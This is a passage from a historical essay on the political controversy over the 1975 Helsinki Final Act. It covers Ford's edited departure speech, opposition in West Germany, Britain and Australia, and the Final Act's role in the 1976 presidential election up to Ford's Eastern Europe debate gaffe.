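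This was a good argument, but the White House made it in a way that few Americans would hear. Nessen told the reporters not to quote the officials directly or name them. The reporters also could not check what they heard, because the corrected text was still on a plane from Geneva. Nessen hoped to hand it out by the end of the next day, or possibly on Friday morning, the day before Ford was due to leave.

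The officials also undersold the document. The first said the conference had never mattered as much to Washington as it had to some of the allies. The second cited the principle on inviolable frontiers as an example of "less fortunate language". Both remarks were honest, but they made it harder to explain why the president should go.

Congress also complained of poor consultation, which Snyder considers one reason for its resistance. In the last week, the White House tried to repair the damage by assuring members that negotiators had dealt with their concerns. On 25 July, the day Ford met the ethnic leaders, James Naughton of the *New York Times* described the day's events as part of a "concerted last-minute effort" to rebut criticism, in a story that Marsh kept. Kissinger told reporters that one benefit of détente was the freedom to criticise it, and that without détente the same people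 would be blaming the administration for missing chances for peace. He may have been right about some of them, but the remark did not explain what Ford was signing.

### The passage missing from the departure speech

Ford's staff had prepared a short speech for his departure from Andrews Air Force Base on the morning of 26 July, and gave reporters the text in advance. When he spoke, Ford left out a passage saying that the United States had never recognised Moscow's annexation of the three Baltic states and would not do so in Helsinki.

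Ford dropped a whole passage from his prepared departure remarks and softened other lines, as shown by comparing the White House's *Text of Remarks by the President to Be Delivered upon His Departure* (1975) with its *Remarks of the President upon Departure from Andrews Air Force Base* (1975). Accounts of the episode, including Snyder's, usually describe the loss of only one sentence.

| Subject | Text given to reporters | What Ford said |
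|---|---|---|
| The conference | "significant progress" | "useful progress" |
| Whose freedom the United States supports | "the peoples of Eastern Europe" | "people everywhere" |
| Berlin and Germany | Washington is acting with its West European partners to preserve its interests there | Nothing |
| Frontiers | The Warsaw Pact governments are publicly accepting the possibility of peaceful adjustments, "a significant concession" | Nothing |
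| Baltic states | The United States has never recognised their incorporation, and the conference does not affect that policy | Nothing |

The cuts removed Ford's best short reply to his critics, a passage that rejected the claim about permanently frozen borders and gave a reason. The remaining four minutes expressed only general hopes for peace and better relations.

Kissinger had objected the day before, in a telephone call with Scowcroft on 25 July. According to the summary in *Kissinger to Ford* (Burr 2014), Scowcroft called the Baltic wording a "disaster" and the two men agreed that it was "stupid". They wanted Ford to leave on a "positive note", and one of them said, "He shouldn't say what he is not doing." Snyder also repeats a story from Kissinger's biographer Walter Isaacson that Kissinger took the sentence as an insult to the Soviets and told Scowcroft and the speechwriter Robert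 Hartmann that heads would roll. If he did, the threat can hardly have been meant for Scowcroft, who disliked the sentence as much as Kissinger did.

The objection was reasonable as advice on speechwriting, because a president who keeps denying that he is giving away the Baltic states reminds people of the accusation. But Ford had made the same denial in public on 25 July, so if it insulted Moscow, the harm was already done. Dropping the sentence once reporters had the text was bound to look like a retreat, so it would have been far better never to write it.

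The timing made things worse, because for more than two hours before Ford spoke, radio stations could broadcast a statement on the Baltic states that he had decided not to make. Reporters were free to use the prepared text from six in the morning, and Ford spoke at 8.18. Nessen said that Ford rose at about 5.15, went over the speech, and rang the press office at 6.04 to find someone to retype his changes, but nobody was there.

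Late that night in Bonn, reporters asked Nessen for an explanation. According to the White House transcript, *News Conference #283* (1975), he said that he saw no great difference between the versions and that Ford had "put it in his own words". "That is just not true," a reporter replied, and listed the omissions. Asked whether Kissinger had played any part in the changes, Nessen drew laughter by saying, "I don't think he gets up that early." Kissinger had made his objection the previous day, though Nessen may not have known that. Less than a month earlier, Nessen had also given reporters an answer about Solzhenitsyn that they did not believe.

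European newspapers carried the story the next day. On 28 July Jackson issued a statement saying that Ford must have been "either intimidated by Brezhnev or cajoled by Kissinger" into backing away from a principled position. The second guess was close to the truth. The episode helped Jackson, who no longer needed to argue about what the Final Act implied because he could point to a sentence that the White House had written and Ford had declined to say.

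Derwinski had asked for a statement in Europe, and Marsh passed on the request the next day. Ford could have met it by adding the missing sentence to his Helsinki speech. He did not, presumably because a sentence that had seemed too provocative for an American airfield would have been much more provocative with Brezhnev in the hall.

### Ford's speech and Moscow's simpler story

Ford spoke on the morning of 1 August, the twenty-sixth of the thirty-five leaders to do so. He had asked his speechwriters to stress hope and, against Kissinger's advice, had strengthened the language. He told the delegates that the principles were not "clichés or empty phrases" to Americans, and spoke of his country's "deep devotion" to human rights. He said history would judge the conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep".

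It was a good speech, and the *Los Angeles Times* thought it was probably his most impressive. The line about promises was the best available answer to the complaint that Moscow was getting its reward first. Ford could not change the order of events, but he could say publicly, with Brezhnev listening, that the signing had settled nothing. However, he could offer no penalty beyond the judgment of history if Moscow broke its word, and Jackson wanted a more immediate one.

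Snyder says that the speech did not reduce the hostile coverage, but two of her examples are weak evidence. The *Manchester Union Leader* accused Ford and Kissinger of approving "permanent enslavement", and a columnist in the *Chicago Daily News* thought Moscow would honour nothing of substance. Both pieces appeared on 1 August, the day of the speech, and were almost certainly written before Ford gave it. An editorial in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* on 6 August is better evidence. Snyder cites it among those that likened the Final Act to the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, which failed to prevent the Second World War.

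Kissinger had warned Ford before the trip that the West had "a more complex story to tell" than Moscow. He was right, but he had created some of that complexity himself. The points he wanted Ford to make, about modest achievements, proof still to come and the need for strong defences, were all true but sounded like excuses. A simpler message was that the Soviet government had signed a list of promises and everyone could hold it to them from now on. The *Los Angeles Times* and the unnamed official on 23 July had each said this in a sentence, and Ford's statement two days later included it too. But these statements came in the final ten days, after two years in which hardly anyone in the administration had made the point.

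Ford's staff prepared a statement for his return on 4 August, printed as *Text of Remarks on Returning From Europe*, which included the line "I am glad that I went". Bad weather at Andrews prevented him from delivering it. Four days later he told his Cabinet that there had been criticism, but that the meeting had bolstered the West and given the East European countries a greater sense of independence.

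His advisers still had not agreed on how to describe the policy. On 15 August Kissinger and Scowcroft discussed a draft speech for Hartmann that called détente "a relationship among mortal enemies". Burr quotes Kissinger as calling the phrase "totally stupid" because it "fans the fire of the anti-détentists". Hartmann was presumably trying to show conservatives that the White House had no illusions about Moscow, while Kissinger wanted to defend cooperation. Either was a possible answer to the critics, but one administration could not easily use both.

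### Could a better explanation have worked?

Snyder concludes that the administration mismanaged the controversy and that this hurt Ford politically. Kline agrees that it communicated poorly, and argues that this was because Ford's years of confidential work on the House Appropriations Committee had given him no practice in inspiring an audience. That explanation seems to fit this case poorly, because Ford performed well in Helsinki and the worst mistakes were failures of timing and coordination among his staff.

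The Baltic statement is the best evidence for Snyder's view. Criticism from the ethnic groups eased when Ford gave his assurance on 25 July and returned when he left it out a day later. The Final Act was the same on both days, so the change must have come from what Ford said about it. Some members of Congress, and the editorial writers who thought Moscow was gaining new rights over its borders, might also have softened if they had heard the full case in the spring.

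Jackson, however, was telling Ford to stay home before the departure speech was cut, so the cut gave him grounds for a second attack but cannot explain his first. Reagan objected to the American presence at the ceremony, which no wording could change. Snyder herself concedes that by August opinion had hardened too much for one speech to move it. The public also interpreted the Final Act in unusually varied ways. Campbell (1976), in *European Security after Helsinki*, remarked that there were enough interpretations "to suit anybody's taste". A message that reassured people who feared the document was too strong would have confirmed the suspicions of those who thought it meaningless.

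Kissinger seems to have thought the opposition would pass. In Warsaw on 28 July, two days after the Andrews speech, he told the Polish foreign minister that détente would be irreversible "despite the present tendencies in the United States", according to the Office of the Historian. He expected things to be quieter after the following year's elections.

Better handling would probably have reduced the opposition without winning over its leaders. Jackson wanted the Soviets to act before the United States made its concession, as he had demanded over trade. To satisfy him, the White House would have had to change its policy and delay the summit until more families had their exit visas. It may have been too late for that by January, when Kissinger told Callaghan that the West had already given everything away.

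## Opposition in West Germany, Britain and other Western countries

On 25 July 1975, the day Ford received the ethnic leaders at the White House, members of the West German parliament returned from their summer holidays for a ten-hour debate on the Final Act. The Christian Democratic Union and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (together the CDU/CSU), had introduced a motion asking Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government not to sign. The historian Bernd Schaefer calls this the most visible opposition to the conference in Europe.

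The motion failed by 250 votes to 170. The governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats then passed their own resolution by the same margin. In the roll calls printed in the Bundestag's *Stenographischer Bericht, 183. Sitzung* (1975), no member voted with the other side. As in Washington, the government could sign without a vote.

### The case against signing

Werner Marx, who opened for the opposition, agreed that the text had no legal force but was not much reassured by that. In the spring of 1970 Willy Brandt's negotiator, Egon Bahr, had worked out a set of "declarations of intent" with Gromyko in Moscow. The then foreign minister assured parliament that these were not binding in international law. The first four then became the Moscow treaty, and in the tenth the two governments had promised to do all they could for a European conference. American critics mostly worried about how the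 ceremony would look. Marx's argument was better because he had an actual case of a non-binding text becoming binding, although promises on human rights could become binding in the same way.

Marx next objected to the wording on frontiers. Principle III of the Final Act forbids "assaulting" them, and Marx said the Russian word was much looser than the German, English or French ones. *Izvestia*, the Soviet government newspaper, had used it the day before to describe policies Moscow disliked. He expected Soviet officials to call any discussion of German reunification an assault on a frontier. He also complained that the Act did not tie the clause on peaceful change to the right of self-determination.

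Genscher, the foreign minister, asked whether the opposition wanted to put off agreements until communists meant the same thing by the same words. If so, he said, it would never sign any. He added that the CDU's own agreements with Moscow in 1958 and 1959 had avoided ambiguity about West Berlin by leaving it out. These arguments rebut a demand for complete clarity, which Marx came close to making, but they don't address his prediction about how Moscow would use the text.

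On Berlin the two sides agreed about the wording and disagreed about what it was worth. The government had obtained a phrase promising the benefits of the Final Act throughout Europe, so that West Berliners would share in them. Marx welcomed the phrase and claimed some credit for it, at which Schmidt called out "Ha, ha!" But Marx then listed what had happened while the diplomats were negotiating:

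- Moscow had sent the Western powers a note denying that four-power responsibility for the whole of Berlin still existed.
- Finished treaties between Bonn and Moscow lay unused because the Soviet government would not extend them to West Berlin.
- Czechoslovakia had refused a visa to a member of the Bundestag because he represented Berlin.

This was probably the opposition's best evidence, because it concerned how Moscow and its allies were treating Berlin, whose status they had supposedly settled in 1971.

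Marx, speaking for the main opposition party, dismissed Basket Three as "a supermarket of dummies". He said that West Germany's treaty with Czechoslovakia had promised "benevolent" consideration of requests to travel and to reunite families, but that far fewer Germans had been allowed out since then than before, though he gave no figures. He also blamed the government for letting the conference finish without progress in the Vienna talks on reducing armies. He closed by reading out the passage in which Solzhenitsyn, speaking in Washington, had demanded control by the press and a free parliament. The White House had tried to keep its distance from Solzhenitsyn four weeks earlier.

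Franz Josef Strauß, the leader of the Christian Social Union, admitted near the end of the debate that the opposition knew the government could not do what the motion asked. His party objected to the whole approach rather than to particular clauses, he said, because Moscow had taken 25 years to reach one goal and would now start on the next. He also told the government that the opposition's "no" was worth more to it than all its talk of détente, presumably because Schmidt could point to it when he bargained with Moscow. By Strauß's account, the motion served to put the opposition's objections on record, and few of those who voted for it can have expected to stop the signing.

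### The government's reply and the party's later change

Genscher was at his best in his closing speech, when he read out the conditions that the CDU's last party congress had set for ending the negotiations. Human rights and self-determination had to rank equally with the other principles. The conference could not create new international law, even indirectly. The rights of the four powers had to survive, the results had to apply to Berlin, and nothing could obstruct European unification. He said that the Final Act met every condition. When he reached the condition that nobody could treat the demand for German unity as an assault, Marx called out that he would not say that.

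Genscher also quoted Kai-Uwe von Hassel, a CDU member and former defence minister, who had called it a success that the text declared freer movement and human contacts, once taboo subjects, to be important. Von Hassel still voted for the motion. The French foreign minister had said that same day, "We have everything we wanted," and Genscher thought West Germany should value the result no less. He warned that if West Germany alone refused to sign, it would soon be so isolated that allied leaders would stop visiting.

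Brandt, by then chairman of the Social Democrats, said he intended to cite the Final Act on every suitable occasion, and feared there would be plenty. Within three years the CDU/CSU was citing it too. Its Bundestag motion, *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU* (June 1978), regretted that the first review meeting had disappointed hopes for the human rights "solemnly" guaranteed at Helsinki.

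By September 1980 the party had drawn up a long list of questions for the government about the document, published as the Bundestag's *Verwirklichung der KSZE-Schlußakte und Vorbereitung des zweiten KSZE-Folgetreffens in Madrid* (1980). The party asked whether the Brezhnev Doctrine was compatible with four of the ten principles. It put the length of the minefields on the border between the two German states at 491 kilometres in 1977, and asked whether they had grown or shrunk and how many people had died or been seriously injured there since the signing.

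The party does not seem to have announced a change of mind on any particular date. In the same paper it still accused Moscow of citing the conference to legitimise its hold on Eastern Europe, a charge very close to Marx's in 1975. It had changed its view of what the West could do with the text, but not its view of Soviet intentions. The CDU/CSU returned to power in October 1982 in coalition with the Free Democrats, and Genscher stayed on as foreign minister.

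### Thatcher at Chelsea

Margaret Thatcher gave her *Speech to Chelsea Conservative Association* (1975) on 26 July, the day Ford left for Europe. She had led Britain's Conservative Party for five months. She said that détente "sounds a fine word", but that Soviet forces had grown throughout the decade of détente. She quoted Brezhnev's 1972 statement that peaceful coexistence did not mean relaxing the ideological struggle. She said that "no flood of words" from a summit would mean anything until Soviet leaders took positive action to show that their attitudes were changing.

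This resembles Henry Jackson's complaint in Washington, and she summed it up in similar terms, saying the West should be ready to give and take, "but not to give something for nothing". Yet she never asked the prime minister, Harold Wilson, to stay at home, and she did not mention the Baltic states or the clause on frontiers. She supported demands for freer movement of people and ideas, which was the purpose of Basket Three, and she praised Ford for renewing his promise to keep American troops in Europe. She criticised the Labour government most sharply for starting to withdraw the navy from the Mediterranean.

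The Spectator's *Mrs. Thatcher and détente* (1975) called the speech the strongest breath of fresh air in British foreign policy since a famous address by Lord Home. The comparison was a little awkward because Home, then Sir Alec Douglas-Home, had been foreign secretary in the previous Conservative government, and a King's College London chronology records that he went to Helsinki in 1973 for the opening stage of the conference. As Conservative leader, Thatcher could attack détente in general, but she would have found it hard to argue that Britain should never have taken part in the conference.

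The Labour government's answer to her is easier to find in its actions than in any direct reply. Genscher told the Bundestag that he had met Wilson and Callaghan on 24 July, and that they had asked him what Wilson, who was due to speak first, could usefully say in Helsinki on Germany's behalf. Wilson gave his address on East–West détente, *Speech by Harold Wilson (Helsinki, 30 July 1975)*, at the opening session. If Genscher's account is right, the British leaders saw the summit as a place to put Western claims on record.

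### Australia recognises the annexations, then changes its mind

Baltic emigrants in Australia had already seen their government do what the American groups feared. It had recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states as a fact, and then it recognised the annexation in law. Gough Whitlam's Labor government, elected in December 1972, wanted a foreign policy that dealt with "existing realities" regardless of the other side's ideology.

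According to *Realism, Fascism, and Australia's Cold War* (Jesse Seeberg-Gordon, 2024), the change began when the directors of a flag museum in Queensland asked why they should keep flying the flags of three countries that no longer functioned. Whitlam's officials advised him to restate the old policy, but he told them to reply that Australia "accepts the actual situation".

During the election campaign of May 1974, the founder of a Latvian newspaper asked Whitlam whether he expected the policy to change. Whitlam replied, "No, not under any circumstances." Less than two months later, the head of the foreign affairs department, Alan Renouf, sent him a paper recommending legal recognition, and Whitlam wrote "Agree" on it. The Australian ambassador in Moscow, Sir James Plimsoll, made an official visit to Tallinn, and the government removed the Latvian honorary consul in Melbourne from its register.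 The government did not announce the change, and the Australian press learned of it from a Reuters report.

The émigré newsletter Baltic News (1975) complained that the Australian government had neither consulted nor warned the Baltic communities. A demonstrator quoted in *Australian Lithuanians. Part 4*, a collection of Lithuanian archive material, said, "Now the Australian government has betrayed us." Protesters followed Whitlam to New York, Bonn, Ottawa and Niagara Falls.

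Australia neither sought nor received anything in return. The Soviet embassy said its position was unchanged, because it had always assumed that Australia recognised the annexation. John Dauth, one of the diplomats involved, later called the policy "dumb" for this reason. *Endorsing Annexation?* (Seeberg-Gordon, 2023) also identifies ethnic prejudice against Australians of Baltic descent as a motive.

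The Estonian researcher Tõnis Märtson has linked the decision to the conference, arguing that the Australian government expected a general Western shift towards recognition and wanted to act first, under some covert Soviet pressure. Seeberg-Gordon rejects this, and the archives seem to support him. Australian officials had treated the conference as other countries' business. They began to use it as a justification only after Whitlam had decided, and one of them later listed it among the "ex post facto" reasons. In August 1975 a legal adviser told the department not to expect any legal recognition to follow from the conference.

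The Australian case supports the émigrés' fear that a democratic government could abandon non-recognition quickly and quietly, since Australia did so weeks after promising not to. It also makes the Joint Baltic committee's complaint about the American consul's trips to the Baltic capitals seem more reasonable, because Canberra had used such a visit to signal its change of policy. The case gives little support to the fear that signing the Final Act would lead a government to recognise the annexations. Renouf later claimed that at Helsinki the West had taken "in effect the same decision" as Australia. He was wrong about the law, but his claim shows that a senior official of a friendly government could read the Final Act as the émigrés feared people would.

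Between July and December 1975, the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, received enough letters and telegrams about the Baltic states to fill a file, *Baltic States* (1975), now in the University of Melbourne Archives. In November the governor-general dismissed Whitlam over an unrelated budget crisis. Fraser won the election in December and withdrew the recognition within days. In *Baltic States 60th Anniversary Reception, Canberra* (1978), he described this to a Baltic audience as one of his government's first steps.

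Plimsoll had warned that Moscow might break off relations. "Look Jim, I just don't believe you," Fraser told him. The Soviet ambassador grumbled to an Australian official at a farewell party that Australia's decision was like Moscow declaring that Tasmania was not truly part of Australia, but Moscow took no reprisals. Its response is also useful evidence about the American dispute. Kissinger thought that even repeating the non-recognition policy at an airfield was too provocative, yet Moscow hardly reacted when Australia went much further and withdrew recognition it had already given. The comparison is imperfect because Australia mattered less to Moscow than the United States did.

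In Canada, Baltic groups joined the protests against Whitlam. Canadian diplomats had asked Australian officials in 1973 how they saw the Baltic question in relation to the conference, and the officials decided that the Canadians would "just have to make up their own minds". By 1974 the Australian government was certain that neither Canada nor the United States was considering changing its own policy. Baltic Canadians, like Baltic Americans, were therefore defending a position that their government had no plan to give up. The Australian groups won more than the American groups because a new prime minister could grant what they wanted without the consent of a whole conference.

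### Why Ford had more trouble than his allies

West European governments had wanted the conference and could present much of the text as their own work. Genscher said that whenever one of the nine members of the European Community had an essential interest, the other eight took it up, and he could point to the clause on peaceful change as a result. American officials had spent two years playing the conference down and could claim much less credit.

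This explains why Schmidt's government sounded confident. It explains the opposition less well, because the CDU/CSU also claimed to have originated the idea of freer movement, and used that claim to condemn the result. It explains the British case better, since the Conservatives' own part in the conference probably helped to keep Thatcher's criticism general.

Practical gains are a weaker explanation than they first appear. West Germans had more relatives to visit in the East than Americans or Britons had, and contacts had grown before the summit. *Wandel durch Annäherung und Grenzen des Wandels 1973 bis 1975* quotes East German complaints about rising numbers of visitors and telephone calls from the West. But those gains came from West Germany's earlier agreements, and opposing the Final Act did not ruin the CDU/CSU. Schaefer notes that the party represented about 45 per cent of the electorate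 in 1975 and won almost 49 per cent in 1976, narrowly missing power, though many other issues affected that election. Few British families stood to gain from easier travel to Eastern Europe, yet Wilson faced less opposition than Schmidt.

More people had a personal grievance in West Germany than in the United States. Millions of West Germans had lost their homes in the East at the end of the war. Herbert Czaja, who led the main federation of these expellees, sat in the Bundestag for the CDU and voted for the motion.

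Better consultation somewhat improved the quality of the argument. The Bundestag's foreign affairs committee had discussed the conference at ten meetings since the 1972 election, and opposition members had visited the negotiators in Geneva. A formal question from the CDU/CSU had led to a full debate nine months before the summit, listed in the Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1974). Marx could therefore argue about particular words, and Genscher had answers ready. But the consultation won the government no opposition votes, so Ford could not have counted on similar consultation to win over Jackson or Reagan.

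Schmidt's parliamentary majority protected him because the election that produced it had largely settled West Germany's main dispute over borders. He did not need the majority in order to sign, as Ford was equally free to sign without one. A majority could also fail on such questions. In 1972 Brandt lost his during the fight over the Eastern treaties, and the CDU/CSU came within two votes of replacing him. He then won the election that largely ended the dispute before the conference began. Americans had never had that dispute, and many first encountered the issue in the summer of 1975.

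The biggest difference was probably the critics' party affiliation. In Bonn they belonged to the opposition, and the chancellor's own side voted for him without exception. The critics could remove him only by splitting his coalition or winning a general election. Ford's critics came from both parties, and he had to win the Republican nomination before he could face the Democrats. Reagan had already publicly opposed the trip.

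## The Final Act in the 1976 presidential election

Ronald Reagan announced his challenge to Ford in November 1975 and won his first primary in North Carolina on 23 March 1976. His supporters then bought half an hour of national television time. Vaquer (2022), a Reagan delegate from California, recalls that the victory and the broadcast gave the floundering campaign a much-needed boost.

### Reagan's address and the word "détente"

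*Text of Governor Ronald Reagan's Nationwide Television Address* (Reagan 1976), broadcast on 31 March, is mostly about inflation, welfare and the size of the federal government. Near the end, Reagan asked why Ford had refused to invite Solzhenitsyn to the White House but had gone to sign "the Helsinki Pact". The complaint about a "stamp of approval" that Snyder quotes comes from this passage. Reagan added that the United States had given away the freedom of millions of people, which "was not ours to give".

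The Final Act took up two sentences of Reagan's address. He spoke for longer about the Panama Canal, and also raised Angola, Cuba, Taiwan and the number of Soviet tanks. Helsinki was one of many issues in the speech, and nobody can say how many primary votes it won him.

Ford's researchers checked the text within a day. Their rebuttal, in the White House files, cited the clause on peaceful change, Basket Three and Ford's assurance about the Baltic states to answer the Helsinki charge. All three points were accurate, and Ford had made them the previous July.

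By then Ford had announced, at the beginning of March, that he would no longer use the word "détente", and had replaced it with "peace through strength". In January he had told NBC that a president had a responsibility "to fully inform the American people and convince them" that his foreign policy served their interests, according to The American Presidency Project's *Interview for an NBC News Program on American Foreign Policy* (1976).

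Reagan replied in his address that Washington was "dropping the word 'detente' but keeping the policy". He was right, and Ford would hardly have denied it, since he still wanted a new arms agreement with Brezhnev. Ford may have avoided some awkward questions by dropping the word, but he also signaled to voters that the critics had a point about the policy, and nobody in the campaign was left defending détente by name.

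### The "Sonnenfeldt doctrine"

The day before the North Carolina primary, the *Washington Post* printed a column by Rowland Evans and Robert Novak about Kissinger's counsellor, Helmut Sonnenfeldt. They reported that in December he had told American ambassadors meeting in London that the United States should favour an "organic union" between Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union.

The State Department had cabled a secret summary of the talk to its European embassies on 1 February. The summary, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, is not verbatim, but it gives the argument in some detail:

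1. The Soviet Union held Eastern Europe together almost entirely by military power. Thirty years of this had only strengthened the region's desire to break out of "the Soviet straitjacket".
2. Such an "inorganic, unnatural relationship" might sooner or later explode and start a third world war. Sonnenfeldt thought it a greater danger than the conflict between East and West.
3. American policy should therefore encourage an evolution that would make the relationship "an organic one".
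4. In practice this meant responding to East European hopes for "a more autonomous existence", but within the limits of strong Soviet influence. Poland and Hungary were his examples of countries that had gained some room in this way.

The column was misleading on the main point. Sonnenfeldt seems to have used "organic" to mean a relationship that rested on something besides troops, and he was recommending more autonomy for Eastern Europe than it had. The phrase "organic union" does not appear in the summary.

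But the columnists were working from a real summary of Sonnenfeldt's remarks, and parts of it were bound to offend. Sonnenfeldt called Moscow's inability to win loyalty in Eastern Europe "an unfortunate historical failure", because the region lay within its "area of natural interest". He praised the Poles for overcoming the "romantic political inclinations" that had led to their past disasters. Émigrés who believed Washington had accepted Soviet influence as permanent could find support in the summary as well as in the column.

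Reagan went much further than the columnists. He told his television audience that Sonnenfeldt wanted the captive nations to give up any claim to sovereignty and "simply become a part of the Soviet Union". He also said Sonnenfeldt believed that their desire to break free threatened the world with war. Reagan had joined two separate passages. In the summary, Sonnenfeldt blames the danger of war on the unnatural relationship, not on the people who wanted to escape it.

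The administration denied the policy without disclosing what Sonnenfeldt had said. On the day the column appeared, a State Department spokesman told reporters, "We do not accept the domination of Eastern Europe by anybody." Reporters repeatedly asked whether the quotations were accurate, but he would not answer. One pointed out that the column had described an organic union, which was not the same as domination. The spokesman finally agreed that he was repudiating the column but not Sonnenfeldt.

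Kissinger told a House committee a week later that there was no Sonnenfeldt doctrine. On 2 April Ford told ethnic organisations in Milwaukee that his policy "in no sense accepts Soviet dominion of Eastern Europe", as the White House's *Compilation of Presidential Statements on Eastern Europe* (1976) records.

Myron Kuropas, Ford's special assistant for ethnic affairs, described the reaction in a memorandum of 26 March. He had heard directly from Latvian, Lithuanian, Czechoslovak and Hungarian leaders, and Aloysius Mazewski had written to condemn Sonnenfeldt's position. Edward Derwinski had seen Kissinger and come away "most unhappy". A Democratic Party official had already mailed the column to his own ethnic contacts. Kuropas thought the affair had undone much of the White House's work with these groups since Helsinki.

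He recommended that Ford disavow the position as strongly as possible, meet the Soviet dissident Leonid Plyushch, and consider supporting the bill to create a commission to monitor the Final Act. Ford disavowed the position at once and signed the bill in June. He was still disavowing it on 24 September, when he told the Polish American Congress that the doctrine "never did exist and does not exist".

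### A platform plank against the president's own policy

Ford arrived at the Republican convention in Kansas City in August without a secure majority. Reagan's delegates proposed adding a plank called "Morality in Foreign Policy" to the party platform. The plank, reproduced by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976), praised Solzhenitsyn, rejected secret agreements and warned against granting Moscow "unilateral favors with only the hope of getting future favors in return". Critics had made the same complaint in 1975 about the timing of the bargain. The plank also used the word "detente", which Ford had stopped using five months earlier.

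The plank stated that agreements such as the Helsinki Final Act must not take from people without freedom "the hope of one day gaining it". This was milder than Reagan's speeches. A newspaper article in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library quotes him as saying that the United States had told the captive nations, "Give up any hope of freedom." The plank did not directly accuse Ford of taking away that hope, but nearly all the delegates must have understood the criticism of him.

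Ford's managers let Reagan's "Morality in Foreign Policy" plank pass on a voice vote. They told reporters that they agreed with 90 per cent of it and that the rest was not worth a fight, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Psychological Harpooning of Kissinger Seen in Approval of Reagan's Morality in Foreign*. Earlier that night they had defeated, by 111 votes, a Reagan proposal to force Ford to name his running mate in advance, and they did not want to anger delegates over a paragraph just before the presidential nomination vote. The conservative campaigner Schlafly (1976) argued in *Reagan's Finest Hour* that Ford's side gave in to avoid a televised vote that would have shown the party rejecting Kissinger's policies.

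Both motives are plausible. Ford won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070, so Reagan would have won if about sixty delegates had switched. Ford then had to campaign on a platform that criticized him for an agreement he had signed as president.

In the same platform, Republicans also said they expected the Soviet Union to carry out the Helsinki agreements, which they said guaranteed conditions for the right to emigrate. The party was objecting to the Final Act while demanding compliance with it. The West German Christian Democrats were in a similar position two years later.

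### The debate of 6 October

Ford and his Democratic opponent, Jimmy Carter, held their second televised debate, on foreign policy and defence, in San Francisco. The moderator put the audience at about a hundred million, according to the Commission on Presidential Debates' *October 6, 1976 Debate Transcript* (1976).

Max Frankel of the *New York Times* asked Ford whether the Soviet Union was getting the better of the United States. Frankel listed grain sales, loans, technology and the recognition of East Germany, and said that Washington had "virtually signed, in Helsinki, an agreement that the Russians have dominance" in Eastern Europe. His question took for granted a charge that Reagan and the émigré groups had been making.

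Ford began with arms control and grain. On Helsinki, he argued that thirty-five nations had signed, including the Vatican, and that the Pope would never have agreed to hand Eastern Europe to the Warsaw Pact. He added that the two sides were now notifying each other of military manoeuvres. He immediately went on to say that "there is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe", and that there never would be under a Ford administration.

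The moderator had already turned to Carter when Frankel broke in to ask whether Ford really meant that the Russians were not using Eastern Europe as their own sphere of influence and keeping it communist with their troops. The question gave Ford an easy chance to correct his answer. Instead, he said that the Yugoslavs and the Romanians did not consider themselves dominated, and added, "I don't believe that the Poles consider themselves dominated by the Soviet Union." He called each of the three countries independent and autonomous.

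Ford's claim that the Soviet Union did not dominate Eastern Europe was defensible for Yugoslavia, which had broken with Stalin in 1948, and partly defensible for Romania, which had no Soviet garrison and often disagreed with Moscow on foreign policy. It was not defensible for Poland, where Soviet troops had been stationed since the war.

Ford knew this. In his note about the Baltic groups eighteen months earlier, he had written that he recognised "the facts of life". The Miller Center's *Gerald Ford* explains the answer as a botched version of a line from his briefing book, which fits the record well. Since March his officials had been saying that the United States did not *accept* Soviet domination. Under pressure, Ford turned that policy into a claim that the domination did not exist. He came close to stating the policy correctly in his second answer, when he said that the United States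 "does not concede that those countries are under the domination" of Moscow, but by then he had already said he did not believe the Poles considered themselves dominated.

Ribuffo (1990), in *Is Poland a Soviet satellite?*, also treats the Sonnenfeldt affair and the election as one subject. The connection matters for judging the Final Act's role, because the Act had made Eastern Europe a political liability for Ford, the Sonnenfeldt column made it worse, and the sentence he mangled was meant to defend him against criticism of both.

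Carter replied with a chuckle that he was not criticising the Pope, only Ford. He mentioned Ford's refusal to meet Solzhenitsyn and the Sonnenfeldt document, which he said Ford had apparently just endorsed. He said he would like to see Ford convince Polish, Czech and Hungarian Americans that their countries did not live under Soviet domination.

Unlike Reagan, Carter did not condemn the signing. He said Helsinki "may have been a good agreement at the beginning" and that the administration had failed to enforce Basket Three. Ford could have used Basket Three himself, since it was the strongest argument for the Final Act and his staff had been making it since July 1975. In the San Francisco debate he instead defended the agreement by citing the Pope and the notices of military manoeuvres, and left human rights to Carter.

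### Six days to an apology

Ford said in a later television interview, quoted in Crawford's *B Obama v G Ford Battle of the CE Europe Gaffes* (2012), that he had not realised at the time that he had said anything wrong. His advisers, who had realised it, begged him to issue a clarification, and he resisted for two days before glumly agreeing, according to RealClearPublicAffairs' *Great American Stories* (2022). On 9 October his press office was still putting out a statement about the contradictions in Carter's positions.

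Two days later Ford asked Kissinger, presumably as a joke, whether he would resign "because your President let you down". Kissinger called it "one little glitch". Ford said his pollster, Robert Teeter, had found him 14 points ahead in the first reports after the debate, and that the figures reversed only after two days of press coverage of Eastern Europe. The exchange appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, Washington, October 11, 1976* (1976).

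Teeter was almost certainly measuring who had won the debate, since Ford was nowhere near 14 points ahead in the race. If so, many viewers were not much troubled by the remark at first, and changed their minds after journalists told them it was a blunder. Ford's delay therefore hurt him, because it kept the story in the news for several more days.

On 12 October Ford received eighteen ethnic leaders at the White House. He told them, "The original mistake was mine," and conceded that he had put his point badly. Mazewski announced that he was satisfied. Ford also promised to sign a bill giving medical benefits to Polish and Czech veterans who had fought under Allied command, and he soon signed it in front of the cameras. Polish Americans had wanted this for thirty years. Time's *Fighting for the Ethnic Vote*, published that month, reports these details.

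Other leaders were harder to win back. The Hungarian-American Republican National Federation met to reconsider its endorsement of Ford. It kept the endorsement but demanded that he dismiss Kissinger and revise the Helsinki agreement.

### What the Final Act cost Ford

Carter won by 297 electoral votes to 240. A candidate needed 270, and Ohio and Wisconsin together would have given Ford 276. The official returns there were very close:

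| State | Carter | Ford | Margin | Carter voters who would have had to switch | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2,011,621 | 2,000,505 | 11,116 | 5,559 | 25 |
| Wisconsin | 1,040,232 | 1,004,987 | 35,245 | 17,623 | 11 |

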